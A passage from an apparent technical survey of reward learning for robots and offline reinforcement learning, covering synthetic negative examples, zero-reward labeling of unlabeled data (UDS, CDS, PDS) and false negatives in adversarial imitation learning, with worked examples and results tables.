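Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, also add noise to demonstrations, but they lower the reward gradually with distance. Their underlying reward is high for steps the demonstrator visits often. A network estimates a successor representation, a vector M that adds up the features an expert can expect to encounter from a given step onward:

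$$M(s,a) = \varphi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[M(s',a')\big]$$

Here φ(s, a) combines a learned encoding of the state with the action, and the reward is the length of the vector M. The network can also give a high reward to a step no expert took, which would draw the agent away from the demonstrations. Negative sampling is meant to prevent this.

1. Take a demonstrated step (s, a) and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the state and the action.
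2. Measure the distance d between the features of the original and the altered step.
3. Multiply the original step's reward by exp(−d/σ²), an exponential kernel whose width depends on σ.
4. Train the reward of the altered step (s̃, ã) toward that value.

$$L_{\text{neg}} = \Big(\hat r(\tilde s,\tilde a) - e^{-d/\sigma^2}\, \hat r(s,a)\Big)^2$$

On simulated robot-arm tasks, the team used σ = 0.3, so an altered step keeps 72% of the original reward at distance 0.03, 33% at 0.1, and 4% at 0.3. The agent also trains on the altered steps, each paired with the state that followed the original step, as if the noise had not changed the outcome.

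The ablation covers three of these tasks: picking up a cube, stacking cubes and turning a faucet. Performance with the negatives was equal or better on all three, and the benefit was larger on the harder tasks. The exponential kernel did better than a linear decay from earlier work, especially on stacking.

In another test, Azad and colleagues corrupted expert recordings with noise. Without negative sampling, the model gave the corrupted recordings almost the same reward as the originals. With negative sampling, it gave them a much lower reward. Because training had used the same kind of corruption, this confirms that the model learned the rule, but not that the rule is right.

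The kernel measures how far a step lies from the demonstration, but not whether the change made it better or worse. If a demonstrator grips a cube slightly off center, moving the gripper toward the center lowers the reward as much as moving it the same distance farther away. The kernel's width determines how sharply the reward falls with distance. If the kernel is too wide, altered and original steps get similar rewards, and if it is too narrow, useful variations get almost none. The paper recommends setting σ to between three and seven times β, although its own robot-arm experiments used ten times β.

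Small perturbations also leave most of the state space uncovered. Even with negative sampling, an agent that controlled a simulated cheetah and explored freely did notably worse with SR-Reward than with the true reward. The method is better suited to learning from fixed recordings, because the agent then has less opportunity to reach states where the learned reward is wrong.

A noisy demonstration is not necessarily bad. Metz and colleagues added noise to demonstrated states and actions to imitate an imperfect human demonstrator, and still treated the results as the preferred option in comparisons. A slightly clumsy attempt should rank below the original but above random behavior. Comparisons can capture both rankings, whereas a fixed low label captures only that the attempt is worse than the original.

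### Editing robot videos to imitate failure

Many recent robot reward models score a video against a written instruction. Large collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so researchers edit the videos or their instructions to produce examples of failure.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created low-reward examples with two kinds of edit. In the first, they kept a video but changed its instruction. For example, they paired a video of a robot successfully placing a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. In the second, they kept the instruction but cut the video short, so that the task looked unfinished. AI models graded each result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) and discarded examples whose grade did not fit the video. People checked every example in the test set.

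The ablation measures a 4-billion-parameter model's average error on the five-point scale. RoboArena is the part of the test where robots succeeded or failed on their own.

| Training data | Error on whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful videos and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

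Without synthetic negatives, training made the model worse on the whole test than it was before. Every training video outside RoboArena had a top grade, so the model probably learned to give high grades to anything that looked similar. Adding both kinds of edit cut the error from 1.450 to 0.845, but synthetic negatives did not improve results on RoboArena. The rest of the test includes failures made by the same editing process, so some of the overall gain comes from training on the kind of failure being tested.

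A larger model trained on the full data supplied rewards for reinforcement learning on a real robot. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, success rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with a person's rewards. This experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the negative examples.

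*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) runs part of a successful video backward. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, reversing the last few frames makes the robot appear to let go. The reward model predicts progress, which is t/T at frame t of a successful video with T frames. If a 100-frame video plays forward to frame 60 and then backward for 20 frames, the target rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4, which teaches the model to lower the reward as well as raise it. Videos of unrelated tasks have a target of 0 throughout.

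They tested the model on attempts by simulated agents at 17 unfamiliar tasks, sorted into failures, near-successes and successes. The correlation between the model's ranking and the correct order was 0.82, and it fell to 0.56 when they removed the reversed videos. The agents produced the failures in this test themselves, so it is better evidence than RoboReward's ablation that artificial failures can help a model recognize real ones. The test was small, though, with two attempts of each type per task.

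### Easy negatives and near misses

Random motion and videos of unrelated tasks are easy negatives. They are almost certainly bad, but they teach the model little more than that purposeful or relevant behavior is good. A near miss, such as a cup placed just beside the correct plate, is a hard negative because the model has to learn the task's requirements to score it correctly. Near misses are riskier to label as bad because some may be acceptable.

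Suppose 20% of near misses are as good as the demonstration, and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. Accurate labels would record those cases as ties, and training would settle at a 90% chance that the demonstration wins, a score lead of 2.2 points. Negative sampling always records a win for the demonstration, so the labels put no limit on the gap. Near misses start out with scores close to the demonstration's, so these wrong labels also produce large training updates.

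Reversed videos can create the same kind of error. If a robot places a cup at frame 80 and withdraws its arm until frame 100, playing the last ten frames in reverse only shows the arm moving back toward the cup. The cup is still in the right place, but the progress target falls from 1 to 0.9.

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota et al., 2026) limits both problems by choosing negatives of intermediate difficulty. It pairs a recorded action with a different instruction, or an instruction with a different action. It uses the pair as a negative only if the replacement is similar enough to the original to be challenging but not so similar that it may be correct. Replacement instructions that are too similar to serve as negatives are used as nearly correct examples when training the agent's critic.

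The method can also replace both the instruction and the action. The new instruction and action may happen to match, so CounterAlign treats the pair as unlabeled and uses positive-unlabeled learning, which allows for some good examples among the unlabeled ones. Adding these pairs raised average success from 35.8% to 40.5% on tests that changed the task, but lowered it from 41.0% to 37.5% on tests that moved the objects. The ablation only compares using the pairs with leaving them out, so it does not measure how much harm they would do if the method labeled them all as bad.

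### Learning the edit instead of the failure

A model can also learn to recognize how a designer made the negatives. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes what a model learns from each type of edit. Training on reversed videos teaches it to score backward playback lower, but a real dropped object falls forward in time. Shortened videos teach it to give partial credit for an unfinished task. Changed instructions teach it to check which task the robot is doing, but not to notice when the robot does the right task and puts the object in the wrong place. Artificial disturbances are closer to physical errors, but the model may learn the artifacts of the disturbance rather than the failure.

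Zhang's team recognized that some reversed videos are physically impossible, but argued that this should be harmless because the agent will never produce such a sequence. That resolves the worry about wrong rewards for impossible events, but a model could still lower its score when motion runs backward and fail to lower it for an ordinary drop.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots. The smaller RoboReward model detected only 4% of the moments when a robot lost progress. They attribute this to the model's five-grade scale, which is too coarse to register most changes. Its training may also have contributed, because a success video that has been cut short shows an unfinished task but never a robot losing progress. The model's final grades were much more useful, as the top tenth of attempts by grade contained about twice the share of complete successes that a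 random selection would.

Wrong placements were harder to detect, and no specialized reward model caught more than half of the times a robot lost credit for one. Liang's team recommends training on more real failures, labeled by cause, but real failures alone may not be enough. VLAC-Cut, which was trained on attempts with failures and recoveries, was the best specialized model at detecting lost progress from a single camera. In tests where robots moved convincingly without achieving anything, or violated part of the instruction, it still scored about half of the failed attempts as high as a typical success.

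## Zero rewards for unlabeled data in offline reinforcement learning

A lab that wants a robot to cut onions may have a few scored attempts and a large archive of the robot picking up onions or cutting carrots, which nobody has scored for the new task. Yu and colleagues, who give this example, proposed a method called Unlabeled Data Sharing (UDS), which labels every step in the archive with the lowest reward and then trains the robot as if those labels were correct. UDS often works, sometimes even when most of the labels are wrong, partly because of how agents learn from recordings.

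### Learning without trying anything

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't collect more. As in PEBBLE, the agent trains a critic Q(s, a), and its policy favors actions with high predicted returns.

Offline training can't correct wrong predictions about actions missing from the recordings. Suppose every action in some state is worth 5, but the critic predicts 8 for one that nobody recorded. The policy will choose that action. An agent that could act would try it, get 5 and correct the prediction, but an offline agent has only the recordings. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the critic values them using its predictions for later ones.

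Offline methods therefore rely on pessimism, which means scoring behavior below its best estimate, usually by more where evidence is thinner. Yu's team used Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which trains the critic by minimizing

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

The squared term is the ordinary training error. The term multiplied by β lowers predictions for actions drawn from a broad distribution μ and raises them for recorded actions. The resulting policy stays fairly close to the behavior policy, the policy (or mixture of policies) that produced the recordings.

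A step without a reward is still useful to such a method because it shows which state follows an action and adds that action to the recorded data. Suppose a labeled demonstration reaches a goal worth 1, and an unlabeled recording leads from another part of the maze to a point on the demonstrated path. The critic can carry the goal's value back along the unlabeled steps, reducing it by 1% per step if γ = 0.99. Those steps have no reward of their own, so labeling them 0 is correct.

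### How missing labels shrink a reward

The zeros cause errors when unlabeled steps deserve more. If the same state-action pair appears in both labeled and unlabeled data, the critic receives conflicting rewards for it and learns their average. Let f be the fraction of the pair's samples that have labels. Its apparent reward is then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = f \cdot r + (1-f)\cdot 0 = f\,r$$

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions in the same state. Action A is worth 1, but only 10 of its 100 samples have labels. The other 90 count as 0, so A appears to be worth 0.1. Action B is worth 0.3 and all of its samples have labels, so its value doesn't change and the agent chooses B, the worse action. If 10% of the samples had labels for both actions, A would appear to be worth 0.1 and B 0.03, and the agent would choose correctly.

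Uneven labeling is therefore more harmful than sparse labeling. In this example, A and B switch order once A's labeled fraction falls below 30% of B's. A robot almost never repeats exactly the same state and action, so in practice the critic averages across similar steps by generalizing.

### The performance bound

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return J of the policy π that UDS learns. With high probability,

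$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_\beta) - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error} + \text{policy improvement}$$

Here π_β is the behavior policy for the combined labeled and unlabeled data, so adding good recordings raises the starting point of the bound, whatever their labels.

The reward bias measures the harm done by the zeros:

$$\text{reward bias} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\beta(s,a) - d_\pi(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

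The quantities d_β and d_π are the shares of time that the behavior policy and the learned policy spend on each state-action pair, and (1 − f)r is the reward hidden by missing labels. The bias is positive when the learned policy collects less of this hidden reward than the behavior policy, and negative when it collects more.

The sampling error comes from having few recordings of each state. It shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. The policy improvement term is a guaranteed minimum for the learned policy's gain over the behavior policy, as measured by the labels it was trained on.

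The example with actions A and B shows how the terms add up. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, the recordings contain both actions equally often, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error. The behavior policy earns (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. UDS chooses B and gives up the hidden reward of A, so the reward bias is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. According to the labels, B is worth 0.3 and the behavior policy is worth 0.2, so the apparent gain is 0.1. The sum is 0.65 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is the true reward of B.

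If both actions have 10% of their labels, UDS correctly chooses A, even though it sets more reward to zero in total than before. The bias becomes −0.315, the apparent gain is 0.035, and the sum is 0.65 + 0.315 + 0.035 = 1.

### When the trade is favorable

Yu's team describes three situations in which more data should make up for wrong rewards. In one, the labeled steps are a random sample of all the recordings, so the labeled fraction f is about the same everywhere and the rewards keep their order.

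Even this case has a cost. UDS multiplies every reward by f, but it does not shrink the penalty for departing from the recordings. If the method maximizes the return minus α times some distance D from the behavior policy, then

$$fJ - \alpha D = f\Big(J - \frac{\alpha}{f}\,D\Big)$$

Labeling 1% of the data has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times stronger. This does little harm when the data come from an expert, but it could limit the agent's performance when the data are mediocre, unless someone reduces α.

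UDS can also work well when the unlabeled data is either poor or excellent. Poor data contains little reward, so labeling it zero introduces little error, and it lets the agent learn what happens in states that a few expert demonstrations never reach. Excellent data loses a lot of reward when labeled zero, but it improves the behavior policy, and the penalty keeps the agent close to that policy, so UDS works much like imitation.

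Long tasks also favor UDS. With an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), the sampling error grows with H² but the reward bias only with H, so extra data becomes relatively more valuable. But the full benefit, which is to remove one factor of H from the sampling error, requires the combined data to outnumber the labeled data in each state by about H² to one, or 10,000 to one when γ = 0.99.

### Data or labels: finding the cause of a failure

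The most detailed tests use hopper, a simulated one-legged robot from D4RL, a standard benchmark of recorded behavior. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent. Each test uses 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones.

Yu and colleagues also trained an oracle, an agent given the same recordings as UDS but with true rewards on every step. Comparing the oracle with an agent that saw only the labeled steps isolates the effect of the extra data, while comparing it with UDS isolates the effect of using zeros in place of the true rewards.

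| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled only | UDS | Oracle | Effect of extra data | Effect of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 | +9.0 | −7.3 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | −12.5 | +0.2 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 | +35.2 | −3.9 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 | +10.2 | −29.0 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 | +78.8 | −0.8 |
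| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 | +60.2 | −22.7 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 | +93.2 | −6.9 |

UDS did worse than labeled data alone in two of the seven tests, for different reasons. In one, which combined expert and medium data, the oracle did just as badly, so correct labels would not have helped. The recordings were dominated by a million mediocre steps, and the method penalized the agent for departing from the recorded behavior. In a separate test, doubling the labeled expert data to 20,000 steps raised UDS's score from about 64 to 99, so the shortage of expert steps also contributed to the failure.

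With medium and random data, the zero rewards caused the drop in performance. The oracle gained about 10 points from the random recordings, while UDS lost about 19. The oracle's gain shows that the random data had some value, although Yu's team suggest that it added neither quality nor much coverage. The two sets of recordings may have overlapped too much. A medium agent and a random one both pass through many ordinary, slightly unstable positions, where the labeled fraction f would be tiny.

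UDS can improve on labeled data alone and still fall well short of training with correct labels. With random labeled data and medium unlabeled data, it scored almost five times as high as labeled data alone, but correct labels would have added another 23 points.

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. With 10,000 labeled expert steps, adding unlabeled recordings raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7 in a medium maze, where the oracle scored 83.1, and from 0.7 to 33.1 in a large maze, where the oracle scored 50.2. Because the correct reward for most steps is 0, these results are stronger evidence that extra recordings help than that the method tolerates wrong labels.

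### More wrong labels, better performance

A robot-arm experiment tests that tolerance. The arm had to open and close doors and drawers, and the training data for each task included unlabeled recordings from the other three. About 60% of these recordings showed success at the new task, partly because the door was already closed in recordings of tasks that didn't involve it. UDS gave them all a reward of 0. Average success still rose from 33% to 56%, close to the oracle's 59%.

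Yu's team then filtered the borrowed recordings to vary the share of successes. With 5% successes, nearly all the zero rewards were correct, but the agents succeeded only 21% of the time, less than with no borrowed data. The agents' success rate rose to 54% when half the recordings were successes, and to 57% when 90% were. Performance improved even though more of the labels were wrong, because the recordings contained more of the right actions.

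The base-rate calculation in the first section therefore can't predict how well an offline agent will do, because it measures how accurate the labels are, and the agent also learns from which actions appear in the recordings. An ordinary online agent has no penalty keeping it close to old recordings, which may be why the same method did poorly in Muslimani and Taylor's online test.

UDS also needs enough good recordings. In a follow-up test on hopper with 10,000 random labeled steps, it scored 97 when given a million expert unlabeled steps. With 100,000 expert steps it scored 82, and with 10,000 it scored only 10, about the same as training on the labeled data alone. The oracle scored 72 with those 10,000 expert steps, so the agent could have learned from them if it had received the right rewards.

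### Choosing which unlabeled steps to trust

A designer can reduce the damage without changing the zeros, by giving some unlabeled steps more weight in training. Yu and colleagues derive the distribution of data that minimizes the reward bias alone. It gives each state-action pair a weight proportional to

$$\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\;d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where d_L is the pair's share of the labeled data and d_π is how often the learned policy visits it. A pair gets substantial weight only if both are high. To keep the sampling error low as well, the data should also cover the states and actions that the policy visits.

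Nobody can estimate those visit rates accurately from recordings, so Yu's team used an approximation called Conservative Data Sharing (CDS), which they had designed earlier for data with true rewards. The critic scores an unlabeled step and compares the score with a threshold Q_k, which is the median score of the labeled steps in the hopper tests:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(Q(s,a) - Q_k)/\tau\big)}$$

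A step at the threshold gets a weight of 0.5. A step that scores 2τ higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 2τ lower gets 0.12. The reward remains 0 in every case, and the weight changes only how strongly the step affects the critic and the policy.

The combined method, CDS+UDS, fixed both hopper failures. With expert and medium data the score rose from 64.8 to 78.1, slightly above labeled data alone, and with medium and random data it rose from 9.9 to 33.2. The method also helped when labeled data was plentiful. On a door-opening task with 152,000 labeled steps of mixed quality, success was 15% with labeled data alone, 0% with UDS and 30% with CDS+UDS. Across ten tasks that a robot arm learned from camera images, average success was 61% with labeled data alone, 67% with UDS and 75% with CDS+UDS.

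In tests with a simulated two-legged walker, the paper's text describes UDS as beating labeled data alone by a large margin, but its table shows the opposite, with averages of 797 for UDS and 927 for labeled data alone. The oracle that shared all the data scored 781, so the problem was again the shared data rather than the zero rewards. CDS+UDS scored 1,029.

Reweighting removes less of the harm when the zero rewards themselves cause it. With random labeled data and medium unlabeled data, CDS+UDS scored 63.5 on hopper, while CDS with true rewards scored 92.3. The critic used to set the weights is trained on the same zeros, so it may undervalue good steps and give them too little weight.

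### Why a crude label can beat a learned one

In Yu's experiments, using a reward model to assign rewards to the unlabeled steps usually did worse than UDS. On hopper with expert and random data, this method scored 67.6 and UDS scored 78.6 in the same set of runs. In both AntMaze tests with expert labels, the reward-model method scored 0.

Yu's team attribute this to the direction of the errors. UDS can only underestimate rewards, while a reward model can also overestimate them, and reinforcement learning favors actions with overestimated rewards. Suppose 1,000 unlabeled actions are all worth 0, and a model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.32 on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest prediction would then prefer a worthless action to one that is actually worth 0.3. UDS avoids this mistake by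 giving all 1,000 actions a reward of 0.

Errors that only underestimate reward can still lead to the wrong choice. In the example with actions A and B, UDS never overestimated a reward, but it set so much of A's reward to zero that B looked better. The argument favors UDS when the reward model is poor and the unlabeled data contains little reward to lose. It is weaker when the reward model generalizes well. On the door-closing task, the learned reward model gave 99% success and UDS gave 12%. On hopper with expert and medium data, doubling the labeled steps to 20,000 raised the reward model's score to 96.7, almost level with UDS at 99.2.

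### The survival instinct

Some offline agents do well without informative rewards, as the constant-reward tests in the first section showed. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced all the rewards in standard recordings with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. On medium hopper recordings, the ATAC algorithm scored 84.8 with true rewards, 94.0 with zeros, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with negated ones. The recorded behavior scored 44.3 and a policy that simply copied it scored 53.3, so the agents did more than imitate it.

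Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic method assigns a low value to any path that will eventually leave the recorded data, so the agent in effect maximizes whatever reward it receives while having to stay among recorded states and actions for as long as possible. If the reward contains no information, this constraint determines most of the behavior.

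The constraint helps on hopper because a recording ends when the robot falls. When the team used wrong rewards, they also deleted the final falling steps, so the agent had to keep hopping to stay within the data. Longer episodes also earned more in these recordings, a pattern the paper calls length bias.

The theorem requires the recordings to cover what the best policy would do. It also requires a "positive bias" in the data, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and is nearly optimal for the wrong reward also does well on the true one. Even recordings of bad behavior can have this bias if bad attempts end early.

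It fails when the data contains many ways to survive. On hopper recordings that mix behavior from many stages of training, ATAC scored 101.5 with true rewards, 65.7 with zero rewards and 48.1 with negated rewards. Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, can't end an episode by falling, and all of its recordings last 1,000 steps. Agents trained on it with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behavior. Data with wider coverage, which researchers usually want, can therefore make an offline agent more dependent on correct reward labels.

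The paper recommends training with wrong rewards as a control, and proposes a measure of positive bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\,0\}}$$

Here J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest return among the three kinds of wrong reward. With 100 as the best possible score, the medium hopper recordings have a bias of about 12 and the mixed ones about 2. A designer considering a zero default could run the same control wherever a trustworthy evaluation is available. However, the team used true scores to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be for every dataset and type of reward, which someone without rewards couldn't do.

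UDS does not use ATAC, and CQL looks much more fragile in the same experiments. With zero rewards, its score fell from 85.0 to 55.0 on medium recordings of the hopper and from 81.4 to 2.0 on medium recordings of a two-legged walker. Deleting the falling steps probably caused most of the drop, since CQL scored only 46.3 and 2.1 when Li's team deleted those steps and kept the true rewards.

Half-cheetah gives a cleaner comparison because it has no falling steps to delete. Replacing the true rewards with zeros hurt CQL's score most when the recordings contained the least good behavior to copy. The score fell from 30.7 to 1.0 on random recordings and from 57.2 to 43.2 on medium ones, but rose from 75.2 to 81.2 on a mixture of medium and expert recordings.

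### A learned reward with a penalty

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a reward model with the caution of UDS. Their method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), trains ten reward models on the labeled steps. In its basic form, it gives each step

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\{\text{mean}(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\}$$

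where σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. With k = 0 this is ordinary reward prediction. As k grows, every step on which the models disagree falls to 0, which is the label UDS would give it.

Suppose each action has its own parameter in the linear version of the method. After n labels, an action's estimated reward is the sum of its observed rewards divided by n + 1, and the uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1). Action A, with 10 labels, has an estimate of 0.91 and an uncertainty of 0.30. Action B, with 100 labels, has an estimate of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.10. Subtracting one unit of uncertainty leaves 0.61 for A and 0.20 for B, so the agent correctly chooses A, whose 90 unlabeled samples no longer lower its estimate.

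A larger penalty can remove this advantage. In this example, the paper's formula would multiply the uncertainty by about 4.7 to guarantee with 95% confidence that no reward is too high. Both rewards would then drop to 0, so the guarantee is quite conservative when labels are scarce.

The bound that Hu and colleagues prove separates what unlabeled data can fix from what it can't. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

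$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0 + N_1C_1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}}$$

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled steps, C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy's behavior, and d is the number of features. Unlabeled steps reduce the first term, which reflects uncertainty about what happens after each action. Only more or better labeled data reduces the second, which reflects uncertainty about the reward. By contrast, the paper describes the reward bias in UDS as a constant that does not shrink with more labels.

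In practice, PDS starts from the lowest of the ten predictions and sets k automatically. The penalty increases as the predicted rewards of the unlabeled data fall further below those of the labeled data. If the unlabeled data has higher predicted rewards than the labeled data, k is 0. This suits the case where UDS discards the most reward by setting it to zero.

The team compared PDS with UDS using 50,000 labeled steps, 100,000 unlabeled steps and a different offline algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL).

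| Robot | Labeled data | Unlabeled data | UDS | Reward prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | Medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

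With random labeled data and expert unlabeled data, Hu's team found that UDS scored 4.3 on hopper, whereas Yu's team had reported 95.9. The ratio of unlabeled to labeled data alone could explain much of the difference. Yu's team had 100 unlabeled steps for every labeled one, and Hu's team had two. When Yu's team used equal amounts of each, UDS scored 10. The change of algorithm may also have contributed.

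UDS beat PDS on hopper with expert and random data, and both beat the agent with true rewards by a wide margin. Hopper's reward includes a point for every step the robot stays up, so even random behavior earns some reward before the robot falls. Setting the rewards in the random data to 0 widens the gap between expert and random behavior, which probably makes the random data easier to ignore. Wrong labels can therefore be more useful than correct ones, so the score of an agent trained with true rewards is not an upper limit on what an agent can achieve.

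On the door and drawer tasks, PDS achieved an average return of 119, compared with 106 for reward prediction, 57 for UDS and 52 for labeled data alone. The AntMaze results were closer when UDS was combined with reweighting (CDS+UDS). PDS scored higher than CDS+UDS on the two more diverse datasets, by 53.2 to 33.3 and 42.5 to 40.7, while CDS+UDS scored higher on the other two, by 40.6 to 40.0 and 37.2 to 29.2.

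### From filling in labels to choosing them

Later work has mostly developed penalized rewards, and Hu's experiments remain the most direct retest of UDS. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends PDS to rewards and values that are not linear in known features. In the linear case, its bound on the error from the unlabeled data is better than the earlier one only when there are more features than steps in an episode. The bound also assumes that the data covers every policy under consideration, not just the best one.

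PDS is pessimistic about both rewards and the value of actions. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks a lower bound only for the reward function. According to the paper, this simplifies learning and guarantees improvement from large amounts of unlabeled data under much weaker conditions. The method is intended for fields with few reward labels, such as deep brain stimulation.

Other researchers ask which steps people should label in the first place. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies this for agents that use each reward directly and never train a reward model. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, keep the labels and use them to fit a penalized reward like that of PDS. Their bound on the shortfall also has a part that depends only on the recordings, which no choice of labels can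 change. The other part is

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

where π* is the best policy under the true reward and α sets the size of the penalty. Uncertainty about a step matters only to the extent that the best policy would take it. Repeated labels for the same step also lose value quickly. In the linear example, the first label cuts σ² from 1 to 0.5, but the tenth cuts it only from 0.1 to 0.09.

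Nobody knows in advance where the best policy will go, so the method, called SURE, selects steps that have uncertain rewards and can lead to states that currently look valuable. After each new label, it updates the reward model and the policy, then selects again. Zhang and colleagues report that, with few labels, SURE performed nearly as well as full labeling across several domains and offline algorithms.

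Choosing labels this way would be risky with UDS. SURE can leave a good step unlabeled because the reward model already predicts its value well, and UDS would then give that step a reward of 0. More selective labeling also makes the labeled fraction f more uneven.

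## Learning from demonstrations when the agent's own behavior counts as negative

The share of good behavior in an offline archive is fixed, but an agent that learns by acting keeps producing new unlabeled behavior, and more of it is good over time if training works. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a widely used way to learn from demonstrations, counts all of the agent's behavior as negative throughout training. This low default is therefore nearly correct at the start and becomes less accurate as the agent improves.

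### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set up a contest between two networks. One is the agent's policy. The other is a classifier, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D(s, a) that a step came from the expert and not from the agent. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how training alternates between them:

1. The current policy acts, and the program records its steps.
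2. The classifier trains on these steps and on the expert's.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, using a reward that is higher for steps that look more like the expert's.
4. The cycle repeats with the new policy.

The classifier minimizes

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\log D(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)$$

A common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which is 0 when the classifier assigns probability 1 to a step having come from the agent and grows without limit as D approaches 1. The second term of the loss lowers the reward for the agent's steps simply because the agent took them, without anyone judging whether they were good.

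In theory, adversarial training ends when the agent behaves exactly like the expert. The classifier then cannot tell their behavior apart and outputs 0.5 for every input, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains.

### What happens as the agent gets better

Suppose every demonstration succeeds, a share q of the agent's attempts succeed, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and agent attempts, with success or failure as its only input. The training data then contains q agent successes for each expert success, so the classifier's best estimate for a success is D = 1/(1 + q). Failures come only from the agent, so they get D = 0 and a reward of 0.

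| Share of agent attempts that succeed (q) | D for a success | Reward for a success | Classifier's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The reward for success falls by more than two thirds. That alone does little harm, because success still earns more than failure, which earns 0.

The real problem is in the last column, which gives the loss that remains once the classifier has learned everything it can about success. To reduce it further, the classifier has to find other differences between the expert's successes and the agent's, such as the lighting or the quirks of particular recordings. These differences can reduce the loss only slightly at q = 0.1, but at q = 1 nothing else can reduce it at all. A large network that finds such a difference can bring its loss close to 0, and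 the agent's successes then receive almost as little reward as its failures.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) found that a classifier memorized its training demonstrations on a task where a simulated robot arm lifts an object. They kept some expert demonstrations out of the training data and tracked how the classifier scored them. It recognized its training demonstrations throughout, but it rated the held-out ones from the same expert lower and lower.

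Researchers often make it harder for the classifier to use the irrelevant differences. They shrink the classifier, or randomly crop, flip and recolor its input images. On the lifting task, GAIL learned nothing without such measures. These measures help, but the agent's successes are still wrongly labeled as negative.

### Deleting the agent's successes

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) removed the wrong labels to find out how much harm those labels do. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key." In a procedure they call oracle filtering, they checked each of the agent's episodes against the simulator's true reward and deleted the successful ones from the classifier's negative examples. The agent never received the true reward. Oracle filtering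 is only a diagnostic, since anyone with access to the true reward could train the agent on it directly.

The team first found that an agent that only copies the expert's actions needs between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations, depending on the task, to reach 99% success. They then tested each method with the full set, an eighth of it and a 64th of it.

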